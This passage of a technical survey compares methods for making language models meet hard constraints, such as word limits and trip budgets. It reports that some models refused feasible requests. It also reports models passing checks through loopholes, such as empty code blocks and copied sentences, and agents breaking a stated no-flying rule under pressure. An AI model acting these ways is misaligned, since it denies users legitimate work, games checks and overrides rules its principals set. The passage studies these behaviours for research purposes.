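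The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the rest of the output will be valid. In this example, the products are 0.6 × 0.05 and 0.4 × 0.90, which give the filter's proportions. That chance is usually unknown because it depends on every possible continuation.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues get around this by revising a valid output repeatedly:

1. The model writes an output under blocking, so it is valid.
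2. The program picks a random point in the output, and the model rewrites everything after it, again under blocking.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version by the rule below, and then repeats from step 2.

```
chance of accepting = P(new) × chance of proposing old from new
                      -----------------------------------------   (at most 1)
                      P(old) × chance of proposing new from old
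```

If each rewrite of the roof field starts from the beginning, the program always accepts a move from "repair later" to "replace now", but accepts the reverse only 5.6% of the time. Over many rounds, the shares settle at 8% for "repair later" and 92% for "replace now". Every version along the way is valid, so unlike a filter, the method always has an output to return, but each round requires extra generation.

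Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues wanted varied test files to exercise many parts of a program, and their files reached more of the code than files written under plain blocking. The library client needs only one plan, and a capable model would have written most of the field names anyway. Distortion is more of a concern where a rule restricts the wording inside a field, as it does for the roof.

### Counting in the text

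Constrained decoding can enforce a 1,000-word limit crudely, by allowing only the end-of-text token after word 1,000, but this would cut the text off mid-sentence. A gentler approach is to show the model a running word count as it writes, since models track length poorly on their own.

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, do this with a prompt alone. Their method, CAPEL, tells the model to put a number before every word and count down to zero:

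```
<6>The <5>roof <4>repairs <3>start <2>in <1>May. <0>
```

A program then deletes the numbers. The model never has to know how many words it has written, because it only has to subtract one from the last number on the page. When asked for texts of exactly 1 to 1,000 words, most models improved enormously:

| Model | Exact length, plain prompt | Exact length, countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
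| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |

The exception was o4-mini. It hit the exact length slightly more often, but its average miss grew from 4% to 48% of the target because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers.

Free topics make this test easy, because the model can say anything that fits. On a set of more varied requests, GPT-4.1 reached 74.9% with the countdown. (The paper's abstract gives more than 95% for this test, which its own results table contradicts.) The quality of the answers, as scored by another model, also fell:

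| Method with GPT-4.1 | Exact length | Quality score | Average extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 9.7% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 | 0 |
| Free draft, then countdown, in one response | 66.9% | 5.33 | 0 |
| Repeated attempts, keeping the conversation | 67.4% | 5.78 | 8.2 |

Writing an unconstrained draft first restored the lost quality but slightly reduced precision. Repeated attempts did about as well on length and better on quality, but took eight extra rounds. The countdown probably more than doubles the output tokens, though, because it puts a number before every word.

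Long texts remained harder. On LIFEBENCH's exact targets, some of them much longer, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's exact-match rate from 4.5% to 39.1% and cut its average miss from 22% to 6%. Across all models, 87% of the countdown's failures were one word short, usually because the model had joined a marker to its word. Falling one word short doesn't break a maximum, so a client with a 1,000-word cap could start the countdown at 980 and be fairly safe.

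### Letting a program do the counting

With CAPEL, the model still writes the numbers itself. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MarkerGen, in which a program inserts notes such as "[500 words]" into the text as the model writes. The notes come closer together towards the end, so the model can concentrate on content early and on length late. For a 1,000-word plan, they would appear after 500, 750, 875, 938 and 969 words, and so on.

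The model first plans the text, then drafts it without a strict limit, and receives the notes only when it rewrites the draft to the right length. If the result still misses the target, the model tries again, up to a set number of times. Across four sets of tasks and five open models, this method missed the target length by an average of 5.57%. The comparison method, which planned and wrote several versions without counting and kept the one closest to the target, missed by 18.32% and used about 50% more tokens.

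The counting program produced most of the gain. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-32B missed the target length by 4.5% with the program. When the model had to write the same kind of notes itself, it missed by 15.5% with a note after every word and by 20% to 35% when the notes were further apart. An average miss of 5.57% is still 56 words on a 1,000-word target. The developer must also be able to interrupt the model as it writes, which Yuan and colleagues could do only with open models.

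Xiao and colleagues use a simpler version without separate planning or rewriting. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, a program pauses it and inserts the length so far into the text. For summaries of 100 to 400 words, this reduced the average length error from 33 words to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 61 to 21 for Qwen3-8B. The share of Qwen's summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. The summaries' judged quality barely changed.

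On general questions, the running count sometimes made Qwen3-8B's answers worse even as they reached the target length, and its quality score fell from 8.06 to 7.50. After training on its own answers with the counts included, the model scored 8.07 and missed the target length by an average of 14 words.

Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with MarkerGen, which used about five times as many tokens, wrote worse text and missed the target length by more on average. With Llama, however, MarkerGen came within ten words of the target more often, so its average must include some very large misses. Xiao and colleagues wrote their own version of MarkerGen, which may partly explain its poor results. Their own method pauses a request after every sentence, which disrupts the common practice of running many requests through a model together to save money.

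### Why counting helps when planning doesn't

*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) tested both ideas in prompts. One prompt told the model to number each word in a scratch area and then copy the words out as a paragraph. The other told it to outline the content, then draft, expand and count. Six models summarised a single letter to Amazon's shareholders at target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. The table shows the average miss as a percentage of the target.

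| Model | Best plain prompt | Numbering each word | Outline first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 29.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% | 40.2% |

Numbering beat the best plain prompt for three models, and outlining beat it for one, by one point. Each target had five attempts, and results varied widely between them, so most of these gaps could be chance. On stories, the plain prompt did better for five of six models. Akinfaderin and colleagues suggest that their method suits summaries better than creative writing, but they tested only the outlining prompt on stories, so the weaker results may come from that prompt rather than the task. They timed one other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which took 57% longer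 with their method and did no better.

These results fit Vasileva's finding that planning first made no consistent difference when a prompt contained many constraints. Planning means setting a word count for each section, which models already do well. Yuan and colleagues found that recognising and counting words accounted for more than 90% of length error, and planning for almost none. A model whose plan gives the Scope section 300 words must still estimate when it has written 300. A visible count helps because the model can read the number instead.

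A counter also tracks only one constraint. A prompt with an exact word count, a banned letter and a required sum would need a separate running record for each, and the records would soon leave little room for the text. Vasileva's planning prompt gave the model no such records. It is unknown whether a counter would still work alongside seven other constraints, and the drop in quality with CAPEL suggests that counting alone already makes the writing worse.

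### Turning a request into inequalities

Code can calculate that a plan costs $52,400, but the system needs a solver to find one that fits the budget.

Suppose two people ask for a two-night trip that costs at most $700, without flying, and with a museum visit or a boat tour. A model could translate this into variables that are 1 for a chosen option and 0 otherwise:

```
train + flight = 1                        one way to travel
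flight = 0                                no flying
hotelA + hotelB = 1                       one hotel
museum + boat >= 1                        at least one activity

  2 × 90 × train   + 2 × 60 × flight      two people
+ 2 × 140 × hotelA + 2 × 190 × hotelB     two nights
+ 2 × 40 × museum  + 2 × 25 × boat        two people
<= 700
```

A solver could return a $540 trip with the train, hotel A and the museum. If the budget were $500, it would prove that no answer exists, because the cheapest allowed combination costs $510. Either allowing a flight or dropping the activity would bring the trip under $500.

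In 2024, Hao and colleagues combined a language model with a solver and tested the system on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. It produced fully correct plans for 93.9% of them with Claude 3 Opus and 90.2% with GPT-4, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4 alone. When the system failed, it usually delivered no plan instead of a wrong one, and about 98% of the plans it delivered with Claude were correct. On a sample of solved requests, the solver took 38 seconds on average.

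Hao and colleagues also tested the system on 39 impossible requests, with simulated users who each refused to change one thing, such as the destination. It found an acceptable change that made the trip possible 79% of the time within ten rounds, compared with 25% without the solver. It did worst, at 59%, with users who refused to raise the budget.

### When the translation is wrong

If the model omits the second train ticket in the example above, the formula counts $90 for the train instead of $180. With a $500 budget, the solver would then accept a trip that costs $510, and its proof would be valid only for the formula that understates the cost.

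Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, provide the strongest evidence that such mistranslations are a serious weakness. They added one sentence to each of 200 standard problems about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house, for example that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. Models either planned directly or translated the problem into one of four formal languages for a solver. The extra sentence often halved the success rate. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost about 30%.

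Some of the failures were code that wouldn't run. When the models could correct such code using the solver's error messages, the remaining mistakes were mostly in meaning, such as leaving out a concept that the new rule needed. Mistakes in meaning don't produce error messages, because the code runs normally.

Translation's one advantage over direct planning was that models held up better on problems with 50 blocks, or with nonsense words in place of the usual names. Adding a one-sentence constraint largely removed this advantage, cutting success on the renamed problems by two thirds or more with every model and translation method tested.

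The added sentence hurt direct planning too, so this isn't an argument for doing without the solver. But direct planning did better overall in these tests, with and without the sentence, which is very different from Hao and colleagues' travel results. One likely reason is that Hao and colleagues' worked examples covered nearly every kind of rule in the benchmark, while Huang and colleagues gave a single example and deliberately added rules that the standard problems don't contain.

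The type of constraint probably matters too. A spending cap is one inequality, and the main risk is a wrong number in it. The requirement to keep the library open is closer to the rule about the yellow block, because the model first has to invent a way to represent it. Before using the formal rules on a new plan, a developer could catch some errors by testing them on a few old plans already known to be good or bad.

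### One budget for several agents

A solver needs the options and prices in advance. An agent that finds them as it plans can lose track of the total. Bui, Li and Liu (2026) found in *HiMAP-Travel* that an agent planning five-day trips one day at a time was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% of the time on day 5. They attribute the drop to the search results that accumulate between the original request and the agent's current step.

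Their system gives each day to a separate agent. A coordinator first assigns every day a city and a suggested budget, and the day agents then work in parallel. This creates a new danger. If $400 is left and two agents each see it, both might book a $300 hotel and overspend by $200. A shared ledger prevents this by handling one booking at a time:

```
book(item):
    lock the ledger
    if spent + price of item > trip budget:   reject, "over budget"
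    else if the venue is already booked:      reject, "duplicate"
    else:                                     add the price to spent, accept
    unlock the ledger
```

After the rejection, the second agent looks for a cheaper option. If an agent can't find a workable plan for its day, it reports the shortfall. The coordinator then cancels that round's bookings and divides the trip differently, up to three times in total.

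With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the system got 52.7% of TravelPlanner's test requests fully right, compared with 44.0% for a day-by-day agent with the same model, training and tools. On day 5, it was within budget 91% of the time. In a separate test on the validation requests, removing the ledger lowered the success rate from 52.8% to 43.2%. Planning a seven-day trip took 72 seconds instead of 190 and used slightly more tokens.

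Budget overruns fell from 12.5% only to 4.1%, even though the ledger rejects every overspend. This may be because the system returns its best attempt after three failed rounds. A developer who needs a hard limit would have to make it return nothing instead. The ledger also relies on the costs entered in the agents' bookings, so it would miss a price per person entered as the price for the group.

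Bui and colleagues call HiMAP-Travel's result the best so far on TravelPlanner, but Hao and colleagues' solver had already passed 93.9% of the same test set in 2024. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the solver had hand-written examples for the benchmark's rules, while HiMAP-Travel learned from 45 training requests. For the library, a ledger like HiMAP-Travel's would stop the heating agent from spending money that the roof agent had already used, but it wouldn't show that a cheaper roof would have left enough for the accessible entrance. A solver with all the quotes would find that combination.

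## Filtering, penalties and repair compared on the same tasks

Separate studies of filters and repair loops can't show which one the library client should use, because their tasks, models and checkers all differ. A fair comparison would test each method on the same requests, with the same model and checker and a similar budget. Few studies do all of this, and hardly any include a penalty term.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

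Vasileva tested planning before answering, one round of self-correction, and five separate tries, each on three models. Planning made no consistent difference. Her fitted formulas give a per-constraint pass rate of 64% at eight constraints, with or without it. One model followed the planning instruction only 56% of the time, but the other two always did, so failure to plan doesn't explain the result.

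The other two methods raised the all-constraint pass rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | Model | Gain | Gain if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-correction | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | – |
| One self-correction | GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | – |
| One self-correction | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.5 | – |
| Five tries | GPT-5.2 | up to 22 | 53 |
| Five tries | Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 22 | 54 |
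| Five tries | Llama 4 Maverick | up to 24 | 51 |

The reported gains are much larger for five tries than for one self-correction, but the comparison is unfair. The two methods ran on different models. The figures for five tries are the largest gains at any number of constraints, while those for self-correction appear to be averages over all prompts. Five tries also take five generations, while self-correction takes two. Most importantly, a checker picked the successful answer from the five, whereas the self-correcting model had to find its own mistakes.

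Vasileva argues that self-correction helps most where a model is least reliable. DeepSeek's results fit this, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing even though it met fewer individual constraints than GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may instead have improved because the second pass gave it a fresh token allowance. Its first answers often lacked the required markers, partly because it ran short of tokens.

### The same checker with different feedback

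Stechly and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the feedback. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds of revision. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Method | Arithmetic puzzles | Graph colouring | Block stacking | Block stacking, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, pass or fail only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
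| Sound checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors named | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, 15 separate tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, 25 separate tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

With only 100 problems per column, differences of a few points could be chance. Ordinary block stacking was the only task where detailed feedback clearly beat just telling the model it was wrong. Extra tries barely helped without a checker, and GPT-4 was a poor substitute for one, rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings.

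Retries again helped far less than they would have if each try were independent. At GPT-4's single-pass rates, 15 independent tries would have solved 54%, 93%, nearly 100% and 46% of the four sets. The actual gains were from about one-eighth to one-half of the predicted gains, so the shortfall in Vasileva's tests is not limited to writing tasks.

Separate tries can still use fewer input tokens than repair. Suppose a request takes 500 tokens, and each failed answer with its report adds another 500 to the conversation. The model then reads 60,000 tokens over 15 rounds of repair if the full conversation is kept, compared with 12,500 over 25 separate tries. In these tests, 25 tries also solved more problems than any form of repair on three of the four sets, though the model had to write up to ten more answers.

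Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, also separated the effect of checking from the effect of detailed feedback. Their models had to produce networks that met stated requirements, such as a connected network with 15 points and 22 links in which every point has at least two links. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds of feedback, detailed reports of violations raised the quality score by 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pass or fail verdict alone raised it by 0.046, or 75% as much. More than about five rounds brought no clear improvement.

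Repeating the prompt three times, or choosing among three outputs, changed the score by less than 0.01. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should put effort into checking instead of parallel sampling. But their sampling runs had no checker, so they weren't filters in the sense used here. The experiment shows that a checker helps, but it doesn't test whether repair works better than filtering.

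### Search guided by a score

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, compared filtering and revision with a method that uses a penalty-based score. Each plan starts at zero and loses points for every broken constraint, for falling short of the goal, and for the wrong format. The method, called Mind Evolution, works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several plans, and a program scores each one and describes its violations.
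2. The program picks up to five plans to build on. It favours high scores but sometimes takes a weaker plan for variety.
3. The model reads these plans and their reports, first as a critic and then as an author, and writes a new plan. It revises that plan a few times.
4. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the model has written 800.

The search develops several groups of plans separately and copies the best plans between groups, which makes it less likely to settle on one bad idea.

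The researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a long-superseded 2024 model. For filtering, the model wrote up to 800 independent plans. For revision, it wrote ten plans and revised each up to 80 times with the same feedback. The table gives the share of tasks solved, the average number of model calls per task, and the average cost per task at October 2024 prices.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Hidden message |
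|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 5.6% (1 call) | 20.6% (1 call) | 20.8% (1 call) | 0% |
| Filter | 55.6% (472, $0.47) | 77.2% (274, $0.10) | 69.4% (444, $0.39) | 1.0% ($0.19) |
| Revision | 82.8% (280, $2.75) | 74.4% (391, $3.23) | 62.0% (484, $2.53) | 19.8% ($3.20) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% (174, $0.29) | 96.2% (168, $0.17) | 85.0% (406, $0.52) | 46.5% ($0.33) |

Mind Evolution solved the most tasks in every column, and it cost far less than revision because its prompts were much shorter. Running the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the unsolved tasks raised the success rates to 100%, 100%, 98.4% and 87.1%.

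The TravelPlanner tasks varied widely in difficulty for the filter. If every try had a 5.6% chance of success, a task would need 18 tries on average, but 80 of the 180 tasks had no valid plan after 800 tries. Lee and colleagues suspect that unstated rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, caused the failures. The other two methods received feedback that revealed these rules, while the filter kept sending the original request. On the trip and meeting tasks, where the request spells out the main rules, the filter beat revision at less than a sixth of the cost. The library client should therefore put every rule the checker applies into the prompt before choosing a more elaborate method.

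Of the four tasks, the hidden-message task is the closest to writing a document under exact rules. The model had to write a poem, story or essay containing code words in a fixed order, with a minimum average number of ordinary words between them. Filtering produced a valid text for only one of 101 tasks, so building on failed drafts seems essential for rules this hard.

It would be wrong to credit the score alone. Lee and colleagues also ran Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner with parts removed:

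| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Score only | 46.1% |
| With the critic | 71.1% |
| With the critic and task-specific hints | 76.1% |
| With written feedback as well | 91.1% |
| With the model also choosing varied plans for restarts | 95.6% |

The search did worse than the filter's 55.6% when it was guided only by the score. Even this version doesn't test a penalty alone, because the model was rewriting earlier plans instead of starting fresh. But the result suggests that ranking failed plans by their violations does little good unless the model is also told what was wrong with them.

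### Repair against resampling at similar cost

More recent comparisons limit the budget, though mostly for code rather than documents. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four models either repaired failing programs using the error messages or wrote new ones. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens and solved at least as many problems with every model except the smallest. This is consistent with the calculation above, since a loop that ends after a few rounds never builds up a long history. Feedback wasn't the only difference between the two methods, because only the new attempts used randomness.

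*CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU code, compared repair with fresh attempts on seven models, allowing five calls each. Repair did better for four models, most of all for Qwen3.6-Plus (9.9 points). Fresh attempts did better for two, most of all for GPT-5.4 (5.6 points), and the methods did about equally well for Gemma-4-31B. Developers can't assume that the better method for one recent model will be better for another.

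*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) compared feedback that located the fault with plain resampling on 32 faulty workflow descriptions, using the same checker for both. The feedback produced a net four more successes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

A filter with a poor checker can be worse than no filter. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), models translated questions into database queries, and the system kept the first of three queries to return any result. This lowered the score of both models tested by about 11% compared with a single pass. Correction based on the database did better than a single pass on the same budget. The three queries were also generated with more randomness, which may account for part of the loss, but returning a result is clearly a weak test of whether a query is right.

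A system can also divide its computation between filtering and repair. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models revise solutions to maths problems without an outside checker. In their main method, 49% of first revisions reproduced the solution exactly, and in those cases the system started a new solution instead of revising again. This raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6% on one set of 500 problems, but used more computation than revision without restarts. Using all the computation to generate new solutions and taking the most common answer matched the main method on three of five test sets and did better on the other two.

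This supports starting a new library plan as soon as a repair loop returns the same text. Restarts would presumably help more than they did here if the word counter and budget check were accurate, because the system would detect a valid plan as soon as one appeared.

### The missing test of penalties

None of these studies compares a filter with a penalty term using the same drafts, checker and budget. Schrader and colleagues tested their logic-puzzle reward against single attempts, and Rombach and colleagues only compared training with and without a penalty.

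When a system chooses among finished drafts, a penalty strict enough to enforce a constraint leads to the same choice as a filter. A graded score can improve on a filter only if the system uses it to decide what to write next, as Mind Evolution does.

Another option is to score drafts before they are finished. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems, with 32 solutions in progress at once. A second model estimated how promising each partial solution was, and a program copied the promising ones and dropped the weak ones. On most problems, this was more accurate than writing 32 complete solutions and picking the best.

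The result is encouraging, but the score predicted whether an answer would be correct and did not measure constraint violations. More accurate scores did not improve results and often made them worse, so it isn't clear why the method worked. An equivalent test for the library would estimate the final length and cost of each half-written plan, then continue only the plans likely to stay within both limits.

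### What each method requires

In theory, repair by code has the strongest case. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* that if code can turn any output into a valid one, a single draft is enough, however rarely the model writes a valid one itself. For the library, such code might drop the optional jobs with the least benefit per dollar until the total fits. They also prove that, if small changes to a solution have small effects on its quality, the quality lost in repair is at most proportional to the size of the violation. A plan $2,000 over budget should therefore lose less quality than one $20,000 over.

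Their guarantee holds only if there is always a valid output for the repair code to reach. If the essential jobs alone cost $56,000, dropping optional ones won't bring the plan within budget. The guarantees in the table also cover only the rules as the developer wrote them.

| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Main cost | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | A prompt | Nothing | One generation | Any requirement is missed |
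| Filter | A sound checker | No invalid output, but perhaps no output | Many generations | Valid drafts are rare, or the model repeats its mistakes |
| Penalty when choosing | A measure of each violation | Nothing, unless the penalty outweighs any gain in quality and a final check rejects violations | Many generations, plus tuning | The penalty is too small, or every draft is invalid |
| Penalty in training | A checker and many training tasks | Nothing for a particular output | Training, then one generation per request | The task is unfamiliar, or the penalty controls only an average |
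| Repair loop | A sound checker and a model that can use its reports | No invalid output, but perhaps no output | Several generations and a growing prompt | The model repeats a draft or breaks something else |
| Repair by code | Code that can correct every violation | A valid output whenever the code can reach one | Writing the code | The correction requires judgement, or no valid output exists |
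| Constrained decoding | A formal rule and access to token selection | The required form, if the output finishes | Preparing the rule, usually with a small delay | The rule can't express the constraint, or the output is cut off |
| Solver | The request as formulas, with all options and prices | A valid solution or proof that none exists, given enough time | Translation and search | The translation is wrong, or the search takes too long |

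## Outputs that pass the check and still fail the user

Filters, repair loops and solvers guarantee only what their rules cover. A library plan can pass a check because the check has a gap, or meet every constraint and still be a poor plan. Sometimes no plan can meet all the client's constraints, and a system that doesn't test for this may waste its attempts or drop a constraint without telling the client.

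### Loopholes in the rules

One constraint in Vasileva's tests required an exact number of code blocks, the boxes that hold program code in formatted text. Of the responses that passed, 82.4% used empty blocks, ranging from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, but the program evidently didn't enforce that, and the prompt didn't mention it. An essay on renewable energy doesn't normally need code, so an empty block may have been the least harmful way to comply.

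Another constraint required the sentences' word counts to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 counted and revised but missed by a word, so the checker failed its text. Llama 3.1 405B's text was less readable but got full marks. The model wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which gave counts of 13, 14, 27, 57, 27, 14 and 13. Such copying accounted for 19.4% of all passes on this constraint and 83.3% of Llama 405B's.

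A stricter check can close a loophole, but often leaves a smaller one. For the code blocks, a developer might go through these versions:

```
version 1:  the text has N code blocks
version 2:  ... and every block contains some text
version 3:  ... and the code in every block runs without an error
version 4:  ... and the code produces the output that the request specifies
```

Version 2 rejects empty blocks but accepts a block that contains only the letter "x". Version 3 would normally reject that block, but it accepts a program that only prints "hello". Version 4 works only if the request specifies an output, and an essay prompt doesn't specify one.

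*TREK*'s scorer closes some loopholes more successfully. It checks whether visits to attractions fall within opening hours. To keep a plan from getting full marks by scheduling a single visit on a long trip, it divides the number of compliant visits by the total number of visits or the number of cities where the traveller stays, whichever is larger. It also counts a visit with no stated time as a violation.

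Stricter checks can also reject good outputs. *TREK*'s scorer requires a visit to last for the attraction's minimum duration or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. Requiring the full minimum would have failed 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans, which human reviewers had approved. In an earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark, 106 of 189 logic puzzles had several valid solutions, but the checker accepted only one per puzzle.

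For the library plan, the client could require the Risks entry to have at least 40 words and name at least one job from the Scope section. This would catch an entry that just says "None.", but not a paragraph of generic warnings about the weather. Vasileva found the loopholes by auditing the responses that passed. Developers should do the same, because a filter keeps any output that passes, and training on a checker's results rewards the easiest way to pass.

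### Poorer answers under trivial bans

Obeying a constraint can also lower quality. Most models in MA-Bench left out useful content to stay under 3,000 words. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that even bans that don't limit length, such as a ban on commas, made answers much less thorough.

Researchers gave models 40 questions that call for detailed answers, such as explanations and practical advice, and added one of eight bans. Six were single bans: commas, colons, semicolons, list formatting, the word "the", and connecting words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or bullet points. GPT-4o then compared each answer with one the same model had written without the ban, and scored how thoroughly each covered the topic. Models complied with most of the bans more than 90% of the time.

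| Model | Average loss of thoroughness | Comparisons won by the unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 99.7% |

The comma ban alone cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.97 to 2.60 out of 10. Larger models weren't protected: Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B, although the two also come from different releases. The newest models tested, Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B, both from 2025, weren't protected either. The study included no leading model from 2026, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would show the same effect.

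Ten people with scientific or technical training also rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which was which, and found losses of similar size. In a smaller test, 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers also appeared in the restricted ones. A second unrestricted answer would presumably omit some of those claims too, so the ban may not explain the whole loss.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the problem a planning failure, in which the model settles on a short answer although it could write a fuller one. As evidence, they had three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of the original length, Mistral 91% and Qwen2.5-7B 59%. When the ban applied from the start, the same models' answers were 49%, 52% and 13% as long as the unrestricted ones.

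The researchers attribute the effect to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Versions of three models without this training changed much less under the bans (from −11% to +7%), though their answers were worse to begin with and so had less room to decline.

They also report that a probe could predict an answer's length before the model began writing. This is weaker evidence of planning because they trained the probe on prompts with and without bans, so it could have predicted much of the difference in length just by detecting the ban.

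Ordinary business instructions had similar effects. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to leave out its opening pleasantries cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. If a client doesn't want a greeting in the library plan, it may be safer to let the model write one and delete it with code. For other bans, the model could write a draft without the restriction and then revise it to comply. Drafting first and then revising also restored quality when models had to meet exact word counts.

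A rule-based checker can't detect this kind of loss, and a model judge can easily miss it. When GPT-4o mini scored each of Llama 3.1 8B's answers separately, quality seemed to fall by only 3.5%. When the same model compared the answers side by side, thoroughness fell by 23.4%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first combines several aspects of quality. Still, anyone who adds a constraint should compare a few outputs written with and without it.

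### Recognising impossible requests

A third of *TREK*'s 267 impossible tasks specify a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, a third require a flight between cities with no direct connection, and a third have a budget below the lowest possible cost. An agent passes only if it refuses and gives the right reason.

Agents correctly diagnosed between 23.2% (Qwen3-Next-80B) and 97.0% (GPT-5.6) of the impossible trips, with a median of 84.3%. An agent that refused every request and always blamed the budget would score 33.3%, which is higher than both Qwen3-Next-80B and Nova-2-Lite (28.8%). Most agents were much better at recognising impossible trips than at planning possible ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly diagnosed 91.0% of the impossible trips but produced fully correct plans for only 4.9% of the possible ones.

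The instructions made diagnosis easier because they listed the three valid grounds for refusal and told agents to look up a hotel by name before declaring it missing. A library client wouldn't list the ways the request might be impossible.

Some models also refuse requests that they could fulfil. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often did this, while the Llama models and Grok 4.1 almost never did. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because the program that built the prompts removed only the conflicting constraints it had rules for. Refusals can also break constraints. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures to avoid a banned letter, 443 were refusals that used the letter in explaining why the task was impossible.

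### Which constraints models give up

Vasileva also gave the models 444 impossible prompts to see which constraints they would drop. (One passage counts only 57, probably the hand-designed ones, which cover 19 types of conflict on three topics each.) When two constraints directly contradicted each other, the models mostly made the same choice:

| Conflict | More often met | More often broken |
|---|---|---|
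| Include certain words, but avoid a letter they contain | Required words (73–100%) | Banned letter (0–7%) |
| Include numbers, but use no digits | No digits (84–91%) | Required numbers (0–4%) |
| Alternate short and long sentences, but make lengths steadily rise or fall | Alternating lengths (56%) | Steady rise or fall (7%) |

The last conflict isn't always real. If sentence lengths must increase, a two-sentence text with a short sentence followed by a long one meets both constraints, and the audit found six responses that used this kind of solution. A supposed proof that a request is impossible can therefore have a loophole too.

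Across the impossible prompts, models met exact word counts 3.2% of the time and avoided a banned word 92.7%. They didn't necessarily give word counts a low priority, since they met exact counts at most 15% of the time even on solvable prompts. Still, if the library plan's required content can't fit into 1,000 words, the model will probably include the content and exceed the limit.

The consequences can be more serious when an agent acts on its plan. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents on travel, web, software and medical tasks where a strict rule conflicted with the goal. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request didn't stress urgency, the agent refused instead.

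Under higher pressure, GPT-4o's rate of following the rules fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Jiang and Tang interpret this as trading safety for success. All five models followed the rules less often under pressure, but only two reached the goal more often, so the trade doesn't explain every case. When GPT-4o reviewed its own plan, its rate of following the rules fell slightly more, by 18.0 percentage points instead of 16.6. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

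Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, repeat these results and add a simple model of the behaviour. It assumes that the agent chooses the action with the lowest cost:

```
cost = pressure × chance of missing the goal
       + λ × (1 if the action breaks a rule, otherwise 0)
```

Pressure rises as more work remains and fewer resources are left, while λ stays fixed. If obeying the rule means certain failure and breaking it means certain success, the agent breaks the rule once pressure exceeds λ. The researchers present the equation as a conceptual aid, not a way to calculate real behaviour. In this model, a rule can be outweighed, just like a penalty term that is too small. Removing the agent's access to flight booking would enforce the travel rule no matter how urgent the request was.

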